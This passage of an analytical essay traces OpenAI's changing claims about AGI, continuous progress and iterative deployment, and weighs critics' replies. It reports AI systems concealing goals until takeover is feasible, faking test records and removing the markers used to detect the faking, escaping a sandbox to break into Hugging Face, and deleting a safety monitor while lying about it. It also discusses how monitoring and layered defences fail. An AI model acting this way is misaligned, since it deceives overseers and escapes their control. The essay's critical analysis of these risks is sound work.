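OpenAI placed itself at Level 1 and thought it was approaching Level 2. None of the levels is called AGI, and in the headline of *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*, Goldman (2024) asked where AGI was. Reporters disagreed, with Axios describing five levels *of* AGI and PYMNTS describing a way to track progress *toward* it. By the Charter's definition, AGI might fall anywhere from Level 3 to Level 5, depending on how much valuable work the agents could do and how well.

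The scale replaced one threshold with four, which fits the claim that AGI has no sharp boundary. It does not support the claim that capability rises smoothly, because the levels are different kinds of ability with no common unit. OpenAI's definitions also gave no timeline for the steps, so a company could spend five years at one level and five months at the next. Google DeepMind researchers had proposed their own levels of AGI the year before.

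### "Sooner" and "much less"

Later in 2024, Altman began to predict that AGI would arrive with surprisingly little effect on society. He said so on the podcast 20VC, as Windows Central reported, where he also expected that in five years people would see "an unbelievably rapid rate of improvement in technology itself". His view of AGI was therefore gradual only in its account of social change.

He went further on 4 December, in an interview with Andrew Ross Sorkin before an audience in New York. The New York Times' *Sam Altman on the Future of A.I. and Society* (2024) introduced the recording by defining AGI as a machine that can do anything the human brain can do. Altman's own account was much more modest. According to Heath's *Sam Altman lowers the bar for AGI*, he guessed that AGI would come "sooner than most people in the world think" and would "matter much less". The world would mostly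 go on as before, growth would speed up, and "a long continuation from what we call AGI to what we call superintelligence" would follow. He said that many of the safety concerns OpenAI and others had raised "actually don't come at the AGI moment".

Windows Central's version of the main quotation, in which Altman says that AGI "won't matter much less", is wrong and reverses his meaning. Marketing AI Institute's version matches Heath's wording. Windows Central also reports that OpenAI intended to treat AGI as a marker along the way and had left itself "some flexibility".

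Altman expected economic disruption to be slow because he thought society had a lot of inertia. He said that perhaps not much would change in the first couple of years, "and then maybe a lot changes", which leaves room for a sudden effect after a delay. In the remarks Heath quoted, Altman gave no reason for expecting a long passage from AGI to superintelligence. In 2023 OpenAI had hoped for a slow takeoff, said it might be fast, and expected the last part to be quick. By the end of 2024 Altman was predicting a slow takeoff, which he had earlier only preferred.

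"Long" is also relative. Heath noted that Altman had recently suggested AGI could arrive as soon as 2025 and superintelligence in "a few thousand days". Three thousand days is a little over eight years. Christiano would have called a takeoff of that length slow, but it is shorter than the time a child spends at school.

Heath thought that OpenAI's leaders had moved their grand promises from AGI to superintelligence. He called this convenient, because the company's contract with Microsoft had an exit clause that depended on AGI. Part of this shift was older than he implied, since Altman's 2023 post had already distinguished the first AGI from more powerful successors and warned of "grievous harm" from a misaligned superintelligent AGI. But Altman also wrote in it that AGI could turbocharge the global economy and give everyone incredible new capabilities, which is hard to reconcile with a world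 that mostly goes on in the same way.

On 20 December Altman said that the term AGI becomes less useful as AGI gets closer. Windows Central reported that he pointed to the five levels instead and indicated that OpenAI had reached the second with o1, a model trained to reason through problems before answering. In an interview published on 5 January 2025, he called AGI "a very sloppy term". PYMNTS's *Sam Altman: OpenAI's New Model Passes AGI Threshold* quotes him as saying of the levels that "you can find people that would call each of those AGI". He hoped the levels would describe progress more specifically than asking whether a system is AGI.

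In a blog post the same month, however, Altman wrote that OpenAI was "confident we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it", according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Now Knows How To Build AGI, Says Altman*. The two statements don't strictly conflict, since people can use a word sloppily even if it has a traditional meaning. But he treated AGI as a vague term when discussing how to measure progress, and as a definite goal when announcing that OpenAI was about to move beyond it.

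Rumours then spread online that OpenAI had secretly achieved AGI. On 20 January, Nolan (2025) reported in *Sam Altman tells AI fans to lower their expectations as rumors swirl* that Altman had tried to calm the hype. Rejecting the rumour required a definition of AGI that OpenAI's best system did not meet, and the five levels had not supplied one.

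## OpenAI's 2025 essay on safety and alignment

OpenAI gave the fullest account of its changed view in March 2025, a few weeks after Altman tried to calm the rumours about secret AGI. In "How we think about safety and alignment", a statement of safety policy, OpenAI used the continuous view to support its policy of continuing to release its systems.

OpenAI said it had given up the view that AGI would arrive discontinuously, in which case developers could prepare only by practising on weak systems. It now saw the first AGI as one point along a series of increasingly useful systems. On this view, developers should release each system, watch how people use and misuse it, and apply what they learn to the next. OpenAI concluded that in a continuous world "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

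OpenAI offered little evidence that AI progress is continuous. It observed that AI models had grown steadily more useful, but it named no result that had changed anyone's mind. In 2023 it had at least mentioned the surprising progress of language models. Usefulness is also an odd measure of continuity, because a model can become steadily more useful to the average customer while suddenly getting much better at something few customers ask for, such as finding security holes in other people's software.

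OpenAI called the release of ChatGPT a "Rorschach test" because people who expected discontinuous progress saw it as bad for safety, while people who expected continuous progress saw a chance to learn. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied that ChatGPT's main effects had little to do with either expectation. He said it set off a rush of interest and spending on AI, brought OpenAI money and attention, and helped turn OpenAI into a product company, all of which someone who expects perfectly smooth progress could still regret. In 2023 Astral Codex Ten had described the worry that popular chatbots "burn timeline". If superintelligence is due in 2043, researchers have twenty years to learn to control it, but a chatbot that draws more money into the field may shorten that time.

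### What the conclusion depends on

Smooth progress is not enough to show that deployment makes AI safer. OpenAI's conclusion needs three further premises, which the company did not set out as such:

1. The next system resembles the present one in the ways that matter for safety.
2. Failures show themselves while people can still repair the harm.
3. Developers apply the lessons before they release the next system.

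Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, doubted the resemblance. He told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when a developer releases models very often, with minor changes each time, and that some of OpenAI's systems could differ significantly from its earlier releases. OpenAI itself gave a possible example when it said it was navigating a "new paradigm" of chain-of-thought models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. A developer can learn only so much about such a model from predecessors that answered immediately, even if the test scores of both fall on the same smooth curve.

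Some failures are harder to notice in time than others. Suppose a model will help anyone break into a company's network but isn't good enough to finish the job. Millions of people use it and no break-ins follow. Its successor is just as ready to help but slightly more reliable at each step, and the break-ins start. Although the models' skill grew smoothly, a developer who counted only break-ins would have had no warning. Reading the conversations would have revealed people asking for help and the model trying to provide it, so close monitoring can catch the failure in time in this case.

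Monitoring is much less help if a system behaves well only because it can't yet get away with behaving badly. In *A Closer Look at Before and After*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine that you are thinking of making your co-worker Bob the dictator of your country, and you test him first as mock dictator of your town. He behaves well, but he knows that the townspeople can still beat him up and refuse him the job, so you have learned little about what he would do with an army. They argue that AI developers are in the same position, because they can safely test only systems that have no realistic option of killing everyone, but most need to test one that has that option.

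Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, reviewed the book in *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), and a commenter under the review gave a hypothetical example with rough numbers. An AI's chance of successfully seizing control rises by one percentage point a day, and it will try only when it estimates that chance at 23%. For 22 days the developers see a well-behaved system whose power grows at a constant rate, and on day 23 it tries to seize control. A very cautious company might trick the AI into overestimating its chances by five percentage points. The AI would then try on day 18, when its real chance was 18%, and would probably fail, which would let the company study the attempt. The commenter could not say how the company should use the result to stop the AI from trying again when its chances were better.

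Fixing visible failures may also make the others harder to find. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), the AI researcher John Wentworth describes a software executive who pays developers to reduce the error messages on his dashboard. The developers fix some errors but stop the program from reporting others, so the dashboard improves while the customers' experience gets worse. Wentworth thinks AI companies do something similar when they train models on human ratings of their answers, because this rewards a model for whatever its raters fail to notice. His argument doesn't depend on a sudden jump in ability and applies even to weak systems. Iteration may still help, since a problem missed in a week of testing may come to light within a year. But if the number of known failures falls, it could be because the model is getting safer or because its failures are getting harder to see.

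Recognising a failure and fixing it also takes time. Wentworth gives the example of leaded petrol, which made engines run more smoothly but harmed people in ways that became clear only after decades of widespread use. AI problems may well surface sooner, but companies also release new models quickly, and smooth progress would not slow the releases down. A company that releases a model every six months and takes eighteen months to recognise and understand a harm will have released three more models by then.

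Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, told Nolan that gradual rollouts may expose the public to harmful capabilities before anyone has fully mitigated them. The danger depends partly on whether the developer can withdraw the system. Mowshowitz thinks a company can responsibly be far more aggressive with a model it runs on its own computers than with one whose weights it has published, because it has much better options if something goes wrong.

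### What OpenAI conceded

OpenAI allowed for several of these problems. It wrote that lessons from one generation of models or one training method are "useful but not definitive" for the next. It was also cautious about assuming "alignment by default", the idea that present training methods will produce well-behaved systems without special effort. It planned to test models before release as well as after. It would also look for safe ways to study dangerous behaviours that it could not observe in the world, such as testing models with restricted capabilities in secure environments.

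OpenAI also accepted that some future models might carry unacceptable risks even relative to their benefits. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, it had promised to change its deployment plans if the balance of risks and benefits shifted, and it now described how. It could deploy a model only in a restricted setting, offer it only to trusted users, or release tools and technologies the model had developed but not the model itself. OpenAI referred readers to its Preparedness Framework, its policy for testing models for dangerous abilities before release, for the criteria it would use. The essay ended by saying that OpenAI was open to being wrong about how progress would unfold and wanted to hear from people who disagreed.

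These are substantial concessions. If old lessons may not apply to new training methods, the next system may not resemble the present one. And if OpenAI would keep a model from the public, it expects that deploying it would do more harm than good. With these exceptions, the claim is that deployment aids safety as long as models resemble their predecessors and their failures are tolerable, which many of OpenAI's critics would accept. But OpenAI stated the general conclusion near the top, as something that follows from progress being gradual, and put the exceptions much further down.

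Trager also understood OpenAI to be saying that it would stop relying on mathematical proof that a system is safe and would instead test the system in a secure environment. He found this strange because, in his view, it makes sense to use every tool available. OpenAI's wording was milder. The company said it would learn from iterative deployment "rather than just" from theoretical principles, which leaves room for theory.

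### Gradual progress and rapid transformation

On 31 March 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"*, part of a series whose contributors do not speak for the institute. The writer welcomed OpenAI's openness and its request for criticism, but found its statements about the pace of AGI confusing.

OpenAI had predicted that AGI would probably change the world more than it has changed since the 1500s, and expected this transformation to start within a few years. The MIRI writer tried to reconcile this forecast with two meanings of "continuous". Forecasters usually use the word to mean that new results follow the past trend. But the writer thought that change on such a scale would need new processes such as recursive self-improvement, and that a predictable trend is not reassuring if it leads to a terrible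 outcome. The writer argued that if OpenAI instead meant "slow and gradual", a common misuse of the word, it was contradicting its own forecast. The writer called it "doublespeak" to say that the transition will be gradual and manageable and will also transform the whole world in a few years.

This overstates what OpenAI forecast. The company said only that the transformation would start within a few years, and gave no date by which five centuries' worth of change would be complete. Change can also be both rapid and smooth, so OpenAI did not contradict itself. But rapid change weakens its case for iterative deployment, which it had said gives society time to adapt. Steady progress provides that time only if it is slow enough.

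The MIRI writer also noted that OpenAI had not explained how or why its expectations had changed, and suspected a public relations problem. The writer thought OpenAI often makes decisions that would be dangerously misguided by the standards of its earlier statements, so it needs to have changed its mind about something. This was an impression, not based on inside evidence. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and longtime critic of the AI industry, told Nolan that the essay felt like marketing and was an excuse to release systems without testing them properly. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory* made the milder point that learning from products in use "aligns well with their commercial strategy".

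### Who has to prove what

OpenAI's first safety principle was "embracing uncertainty", and the company took uncertainty as a reason to go ahead and find out. The MIRI writer thought that if there is a decent chance that superintelligence will kill everyone, the obvious response is to wait until someone knows how to build it safely. The writer pointed out that people can often learn what they need from existing evidence, without building a superintelligence. For example, the history of life over the past 50,000 years suggests that more intelligent creatures have a powerful advantage over less intelligent ones.

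The reply compares OpenAI's language with a 1954 advertisement in which the tobacco industry questioned the statistics on lung cancer, and a 1997 advertisement in which Mobil said that science would probably know more about global warming within a decade. The comparison is harsh, because the tobacco companies cast doubt on whether their product was dangerous, whereas OpenAI listed dangers up to an "irrecoverable loss of human thriving". But all three used open questions as a reason to continue their business while waiting for answers.

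The reply also gives more damaging evidence that OpenAI had left out difficulties it once acknowledged. OpenAI's example of a safety method that improves along with AI was its June 2022 finding that AI-written critiques help people notice flaws. A year after that finding, OpenAI announced that its existing alignment techniques "will not scale to superintelligence", because people could not reliably supervise systems much smarter than themselves. The essay also recommended remote monitoring, secure containment and reliable fail-safes to keep control of autonomous systems. In a 2015 blog post, Altman had discussed similar precautions and doubted that they would work for anything except accidental errors, since "humans will always be the weak link".

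These omissions matter because OpenAI's plan for the most dangerous systems depends on help from AI. The company wrote that it believed increased intelligence could be used to align superintelligence, but admitted that this was "not yet proven". The MIRI writer asked what happens before AI is capable enough to do this. At some level of ability, AI could solve the alignment problem, and at some level it could cause a global catastrophe. Nobody knows where these levels are, or whether they differ meaningfully.

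The argument from continuity depends heavily on whether AI can provide useful help well before it can cause a catastrophe. Smooth progress gives developers time to use that help against the catastrophic abilities if it arrives well before them, but not if it arrives after. OpenAI gave no reason to expect the help to come first.

The writer concluded that a company building technology it cannot yet control should have to show that the technology will not kill everyone, rather than critics having to show that it will. Brundage had made a similar complaint about the burden of proof in the passage on GPT-2. It's hard to say what would meet this burden, because a convincing demonstration would seem to require either a theory of alignment that nobody has or tests on the systems in question. The writer accepted that companies should therefore stop racing to build superintelligence.

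### Precautions that stop working

Mowshowitz was more sympathetic. He thought the document was mostly very good, given its assumptions, and called on the other laboratories to publish a similar one. He agreed that no sharp line separates AGI from what comes before, and did not expect AI to go instantly from being of little use to improving itself. But he objected that precautions can stop working, or no longer match the new dangers, from one model to the next, even without a dramatic jump in overall ability. He called this kind of shift a phase change.

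He thought several had already happened, and said progress had felt discontinuous with GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, o1 and Deep Research, a tool that carries out research tasks on the web. These impressions are weak evidence, since users can experience a jump when a steadily improving system first becomes good enough for their work. But his main concern was about the future and doesn't depend on these examples. He expected a rise in ability and a failure of safety methods to come together, because the first would often cause the second. For example, a model that becomes good enough at understanding its overseers may become more useful and harder to oversee in the same release. He also pointed to jobs in which AI is of limited use as long as a human has to take part. Once a model can do the last human step, it becomes much more valuable, but there is no longer a person involved who might notice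 a mistake.

OpenAI hoped to guard against surprises with several layers of protection, such as safety training, monitoring and information security, all of which would have to fail before an incident occurred. If four layers each catch 90% of failures independently, one failure in 10,000 gets past them all, but if whatever defeats one layer defeats the rest, one in ten does. Mowshowitz suspected that the layers become more likely to fail together as models become more capable, because the skills that get a model past one layer mostly get it past the others. He advised treating the extra layers as one additional chance at most when the stakes are high, though he thought they would help more against ordinary misuse.

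Mowshowitz supported iterative deployment for the time being, with proper precautions. But he thought it worked well only for developers who also used it to learn when they should stop. He argued that AI was improving exponentially, so anyone who waited for visible harm would respond too late. OpenAI later moved some way towards his position in *AI progress and recommendations*. It called the risks of superintelligent systems potentially catastrophic, and said that empirical safety research could help to decide whether the whole field should slow down as it approached recursive self-improvement.

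Mowshowitz also believed that OpenAI released its models mainly for business reasons, and that it was more or less a coincidence that there was a safety case for release too. While both cases favour release, nobody can tell from OpenAI's releases which one it is following. A better test of its motives than anything in the essay would probably be whether it still released a model that customers wanted when the safety case was against release.

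### The case for learning from deployed systems

Barak's review is probably the best defence of the inference OpenAI drew, although he was responding to Yudkowsky and Soares's book and speaking for himself. He thought the book drew too sharp a line between present AI and superintelligence. He argued that growth in capabilities had so far been continuous, "though exponential", and that different skills pass the human level at different times. If this continued, as he expected, developers would have more than one chance to get alignment right. They could learn from deployed systems, and would probably see a growing series of accidents long before any system could kill everyone. People would also be using AI to defend themselves and to study how to control it, so society would grow more capable along with the models.

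Deployment has revealed misbehaviour. Astral Codex Ten noted in 2023 that recent AIs had tried to lie to, blackmail, threaten and seduce their users. By 2025, commenters on Barak's review could add conversations that seemed to bring on psychosis and models that deleted whole codebases. Some of these failures would be difficult to find in a laboratory. An afternoon of testing can't easily show what happens to a lonely person who talks to a model every night for three months, and no company can hire enough testers to imitate millions of users. Misuse supports OpenAI's argument even more strongly, because criminals think of uses that developers don't.

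The dispute is about whether such lessons carry over to systems that could take control. Yudkowsky replied to Barak that even if the change is gradual, lessons from failures people can learn from must still generalise to failures that would kill the people who would have learned. Another commenter quoted an earlier answer to this argument, which was that a machine built in America usually works in Australia, and that a change of conditions matters only if it affects how the machine works. That is fair, but Yudkowsky and Soares had given a reason to think this change does matter, which is that a system that could succeed in taking over has a motive to try that a weaker one lacks.

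Barak found it highly unlikely that AI systems would hide their intentions so well. Companies would release many generations of models and give each more responsibility than the last. Every generation would have to conceal its aims perfectly, while still making mistakes at everything else, for there to be no warning. Each model would also have many copies, and some might reveal their aims. If a thousand copies each had an independent 1% chance of doing so, the chance that none did would be about one in 23,000. However, copies of one model are far from independent, and whatever prevents one from revealing its aims may prevent the others too.

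A commenter whom Barak addressed as Ryan described how concealment could defeat the plan even if AI systems were imperfect at it at first. In this scenario, AI systems can reliably hide bad intentions above some level of ability, but can take over only at a much higher level. Researchers can then study only the weaker systems, which are still bad at hiding, and must hope that what they learn applies to the strongest. Near the point where hiding becomes reliable, they will struggle to tell whether a new training method has removed the bad intentions or taught the system to conceal them. Barak agreed that such behaviour was among the hardest to study, but thought that research on present models could still be useful. He cited a paper he had co-written in which the researchers observed some tendency to pursue covert goals. Another commenter, apparently a co-author, expected observed misbehaviour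 to fall to zero as models became better at recognising tests, and thought this would look like progress.

Barak's defence is much stronger on whether failures will be visible than on whether anyone will act on them. He said more than once that safety would not come by default, and that people might explain the failures away. If things went badly, he expected the reason to be that humanity "had many shots and missed them all". Several commenters replied that this was already happening, as companies patched individual failures without fixing the underlying problem. Barak's forecast that failures would grow can at least be tested, and OpenAI's agents did cause serious incidents in 2026.

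Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work on governance at OpenAI, agreed that progress would be fairly continuous but thought it would be too fast for the most useful kind of warning, such as an AI system taking over its company's data centre before people catch it and shut it down. Barak answered that several companies would be rapidly training and releasing models, so the difference between one model and the next would be small. He conceded that the situation would be riskier if one company had no competition and used its best models only internally.

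That concession is awkward for the essay, because OpenAI proposed roughly this response to unacceptable risks: keeping a model inside the company or among trusted users. The precaution is sensible, but it leaves fewer people who might discover how the model fails. OpenAI would then learn least from deployment about its riskiest models, and would have to rely more on secure testing and theory.

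## Altman's "Gentle Singularity" and what OpenAI's leaders said in 2026

In June 2025, three months after OpenAI's essay on safety, Altman applied the continuous view to the technological singularity, which people had usually imagined as abrupt. Vernor Vinge used the term for a point beyond which nobody can predict the future, because people no longer shape it. In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman (2025) wrote that "the takeoff has started" and that so far it was much less weird than it seemed it should be.

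### Fast progress that feels ordinary

Altman expected AI to become more capable very quickly. He thought AI systems would probably work out novel insights in 2026, and that robots might do tasks in the real world in 2027. He expected intelligence and energy to become "wildly abundant" during the 2030s, and thought scientists might solve high-energy physics one year and begin colonising space the next. He also expected whole classes of jobs to go away. He called OpenAI a "superintelligence research company". He had called the term AGI sloppy in January, and now used it only once, to recall how strange a prediction of "something close to AGI" by 2025 would have sounded in 2020.

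He also predicted that people would go from being amazed that AI could write a beautiful paragraph to wondering when it would write a beautiful novel. Wonders would "become routine, and then table stakes", meaning the minimum people expect. People would still love their families and swim in lakes, and living through the singularity would probably feel "impressive but manageable".

He based this second forecast on the previous five years, which would have sounded incredible in advance but had not felt that way to the people living through them. This is decent evidence that people adjust quickly to new tools, but much weaker evidence of how large a change is, because people also get used to things that harm them. Someone who moves next to an airport may stop noticing the noise within a few months, even though the planes are as loud as before.

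People also adjust to some changes faster than others. They take a chatbot for granted within weeks, but retraining for a new occupation can take years, and the change in jobs after the industrial revolution, Altman's historical example, took generations. If AI became twice as capable every year, a worker who lost her job and retrained for three years would return to compete with systems eight times as capable as the ones that had replaced her. Altman's calm future also depended on solving the alignment problem, which he listed as the first step of the best path forward. He noted that a small misalignment, multiplied by hundreds of millions of users, could do a great deal of harm.

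Altman therefore claimed two of the four things that "continuous" can mean: that capability rises smoothly and that society feels the effects gradually. He did not claim that progress would be slow. He was inconsistent about whether there is a sharp line. He wrote that the singularity "happens bit by bit", but he opened by saying that "we are past the event horizon". An event horizon is the boundary around a black hole beyond which nothing can return. A traveller falling into a large enough black hole would notice nothing unusual while crossing it, so the metaphor suits a change that feels gentle, though it also suggests that nobody can go back.

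### Two smooth curves

Altman's main image for the singularity was an exponential curve that "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards" but is really "one smooth curve". Let *x* stand for the capability of AI systems, in some suitable unit, and *t* for time in years. Exponential growth means that

*dx/dt = kx*

so capability grows at a rate proportional to its present level. The doubling time is about 0.69/*k* and never changes. If *k* is 0.69 a year, capability doubles every year. Someone looking five years ahead then sees systems 32 times as capable as today's, and someone looking five years back sees systems with one thirty-second of today's capability. The future looks steep and the past looks flat, as Altman said.

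But an exponential curve would look the same from ten years earlier or ten years later, so we can't tell from how it looks now that takeoff has begun or that we have passed an event horizon.

Altman also described self-reinforcing loops, which produce a different curve. Researchers were already using AI to do AI research faster, which he called a "larval version of recursive self-improvement". The money that AI earned was paying for more data centres, and robots might one day build more robots. He wrote that if AI let researchers do a decade's work in a year, or a month, "the rate of progress will obviously be quite different". In the equation, this means that *k* rises as *x* rises. One simple way to represent it is

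*dx/dt = kx*<sup>1.5</sup>

Each doubling takes about 0.71 times as long as the one before. With *x* = 1 at the start and *k* = 0.69 a year, the solution is *x* = (1 − *kt*/2)<sup>−2</sup>, which goes to infinity after about 2.9 years.

| Capability (start = 1) | Years to reach it with a constant doubling time | Years to reach it with the self-reinforcing loop | Length of the latest doubling in the loop |
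|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.85 | 44 weeks |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.45 | 31 weeks |
| 8 | 3.0 | 1.87 | 22 weeks |
| 16 | 4.0 | 2.17 | 16 weeks |
| 64 | 6.0 | 2.54 | 8 weeks |
| 1,024 | 10.0 | 2.81 | 2 weeks |

Neither curve has a jump or a kink before the second one diverges, and both look steep ahead and flat behind. For most of the first year, an observer could hardly tell them apart. But the first takes ten years to grow a thousandfold, while the second takes less than three, and its last doubling before that point takes two weeks. Altman's description fits both, so a smooth curve does not show that the singularity will be gentle.

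This is an illustration, not a forecast, because nobody knows the right exponent or even a unit in which to measure capability. Real growth also couldn't become infinite, since chips, electricity or the time needed to run experiments would run short first. If the exponent were below 1, each doubling would take longer than the last. Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that a steady climb would need diminishing returns of exactly the right strength, which in this model means an exponent of exactly 1. That argument is weaker than it sounds, because with an exponent of 1.05, growth would look much like a steady exponential for the first ten years and would take 29 years to become infinite.

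To find out which kind of curve we are on, researchers would have to measure whether each doubling takes less time than the last. Altman offered no such measurement. He mentioned scientists who said AI had made them two or three times more productive, which could be a one-time gain or an early sign of a loop.

Kahn (2025), in *Past the event horizon?*, reported that some readers wondered what new development had prompted the essay, while others accused Altman of shameless hype. Kahn placed Altman in the slow, "or at least, slowish" takeoff camp, and thought new research supported Altman's claim that self-improvement had begun. In that research, Jeff Clune, of the University of British Columbia and Google DeepMind, and a team from the Tokyo company Sakana AI had built the Darwin Goedel Machine, a program that rewrites its own code. It reads the logs of its performance on a programming test,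 proposes one change to itself, makes the change and is tested again. It keeps every version that works, even those that score worse than the versions they came from, so that later versions can branch from any of them. After 80 generations, its score on one common test had risen from 20% to 50%.

The program also faked records of tests it had not run. When the researchers rewarded it for faking less, it often did, but in some cases it removed the markers they were using to detect the faking. Kahn concluded that it was not yet clear whether the singularity would be gentle.

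The experiment shows that such a loop can run, but the loop was only partial because the program improved its own tools and methods without changing the underlying language model. The rise from 20% to 50% also doesn't show whether each improvement made the next one easier to find, which an exponent above 1 requires.

### "Surprisingly constant"

In "AI progress and recommendations", published in November 2025, OpenAI again distinguished what AI can do from how much it changes daily life. Its example was the popular version of the Turing test, in which a computer has to pass for a human in conversation. OpenAI wrote that this milestone had felt impossibly far off, then "all of a sudden" close, and then was suddenly in the past. That abruptness is strange if progress follows a smooth curve, but OpenAI also wrote that the milestone had gone "whooshing by" without changing much about the world.

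OpenAI expected this pattern to continue. It said that in a few years AI had gone from doing software tasks that take a person a few seconds to doing ones that take more than an hour, and it expected AI to do tasks that take days or weeks soon. It admitted that it did not know how to think about systems that could do centuries of human work. But it still expected day-to-day life to feel "surprisingly constant", citing inertia as Altman had in 2024.

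OpenAI then described two schools of thought about AI. One holds that AI is a normal technology, like the printing press or the internet, and that society will have a chance to adapt to it through ordinary public policy. The other expects superintelligence to develop and spread at a speed humanity has never seen, in which case typical regulation won't do much. OpenAI thought that AI at roughly its present level fit the first view and should face minimal additional regulation, but that superintelligence might require working closely with the executive branches of several governments.

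If capability rises smoothly, however, some models will fall between the two, and OpenAI did not say at what point one kind of policy should replace the other. A company that sells those models has an interest in treating them as normal technology for as long as possible.

### "We are now, like, in the singularity"

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that agents running on its models had escaped from their sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain them, reached the internet and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had been testing how well the models could find and exploit weaknesses in software, with their safeguards deliberately reduced, and the agents were apparently trying to do better on the test. Shivam reported in *AI singularity explained* that Hugging Face's investigators counted about 17,600 separate actions over several days, and that the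 agents changed tactics whenever something blocked them.

Days later Altman said on the Relentless podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity", and added, "This is the moment." *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Altman also expected superintelligence to be "hugely positive", and said he was thinking about what to do next for the first time in more than a decade. A year earlier he had said that the singularity happens bit by bit.

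Most of the researchers whose responses Shivam collected disagreed with Altman. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, doubted that Altman believed his own claim, because Altman had recently given March 2028 as the date by which AI might be doing a large share of OpenAI's research. Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville said that progress could be rapid without being a singularity. Ajay Agrawal of the University of Toronto argued that AI systems don't want anything, and that any purpose they show comes from the people who set their objectives. The author James Barrat agreed with Altman, and thought the attack on Hugging Face showed that AI had already slipped from human control.

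Brian Jackson of the consultancy Info-Tech Research Group disputed that reading of the attack. He told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a singularity would involve AI that set its own goals and could sustain itself. The agents had crossed a boundary, but they were still trying to complete a task people had given them, and OpenAI could shut them down. That seems right, but it is only partly reassuring, because an agent that breaks into another company while pursuing an assigned goal can do as much damage as one that chose its own goal.

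Bostrom compared the singularity to falling into a black hole, because people may be unable to tell when they have entered it. He thought that existing systems, which cannot yet learn continually, showed only the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement. His comparison supports Altman's suggestion that people could enter the singularity without noticing, but it also makes Altman's claim very hard to test. In Ray Kurzweil's popular account, the singularity is an unmistakable break. If it can instead begin while people are in control and life seems normal, then normal life is no evidence that it hasn't begun. Quiroz-Gutierrez points out that people could also take each new capability as another sign that it has.

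OpenAI's own figures cast doubt on Shivam's suggestion that recursive self-improvement is at least a threshold researchers can check, one that a system has either crossed or not. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reported that by mid-August the company's research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of AI agent effort for every human workday. OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction. But more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours still needed at least one human intervention, and researchers handed over very little of the high-level planning.

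AI was therefore doing a growing share of the work, but it was not running the loop by itself. The figures also don't give the exponent in the growth equation, because they measure how much agents work rather than how much they speed up research. Three days of agent work might save a researcher three days or half an hour.

### An era without a moment

OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Brockman told Stratechery, "In some ways I would say we're into the AGI era now". In the same interview, he recalled that the founders had once expected an agreed moment when AGI arrived. He would not say whether the era began with the model before Astra, Astra itself or the next one, but he expected OpenAI to cross "most people's AGI threshold" somewhere among the three.

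This position is coherent, because people can agree that AGI has arrived without agreeing on exactly when. But someone who announces its arrival should be able to say what AGI is, and AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) objects that Brockman gave no definition or test for it. Neither did Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, who said after Astra's release that AGI had arrived. The society adds that no generally accepted empirical test exists.

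One reason may be that the term covers at least two qualities. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that generality and level of intelligence are separate dimensions. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were barely articulate but general, so in his view AGI arrived with them. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, thinks today's systems still don't qualify, because a truly intelligent one would not need to read the entire internet. The two men disagree by at least several years about when AGI arrives, and no test score for Astra would settle that disagreement.

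Brockman also offered a way to reconcile smooth progress with sudden advances. "If you zoom out, everything's an exponential", he said, but zooming in reveals shifts from one method to another. This is plausible, and Kurzweil had described the history of computing in a similar way. But a shift that doesn't show on a thirty-year chart might still last two years, and people live and make laws on that shorter timescale.

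Pachocki was much less relaxed in his essay *An Alien Mind*, published three days after the launch. He expected the systems of the next few years to represent "further capability jumps of equal or larger magnitude" and increasingly to drive their own development. He was comparing these jumps with the progress since mid-2023, when OpenAI first became confident that it could scale up the training of reasoning models, so a jump here means a change over about three years, not a return to the discontinuous view. He still believed that, over several years, AI becomes more intelligent as developers scale it to larger computers.

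He had changed the conclusion. In March 2025 OpenAI treated uncertainty as a reason to release systems and learn from them. Pachocki wrote that developers had no satisfactory theory of how a model's training carries over to new situations, so they depended on checking its behaviour, and their best method of checking was getting worse. OpenAI had relied mainly on chain-of-thought monitoring, or reading the reasoning that a model writes out as it works. This had become less reliable because models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, which developers have to supervise. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing any of it down.

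This is close to the kind of phase change that Mowshowitz warned about in 2025, because the same improvement that made models more capable also weakened a precaution. In October OpenAI disclosed a small example of the danger. An Astra agent had removed a safety monitor from some code and lied about it, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026).

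Pachocki concluded that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly "at maximum speed for much longer". He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards. He wanted developers to build up safety cases for more capable systems, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. He also wanted companies' voluntary policies to become "widely mandated safety bars for continued development", which auditors, governments or international bodies would enforce.

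Under such a rule, a developer that could not make its safety case would have to stop before training a stronger model. The burden of proof would fall on the company, as Brundage and the MIRI writer had wanted. The rule would also suit AGI that has no clear starting line, because each new system would need its own case whether or not anyone called it AGI. But monitoring supplies much of the evidence for a safety case, and Pachocki had just explained that monitoring was becoming less reliable.

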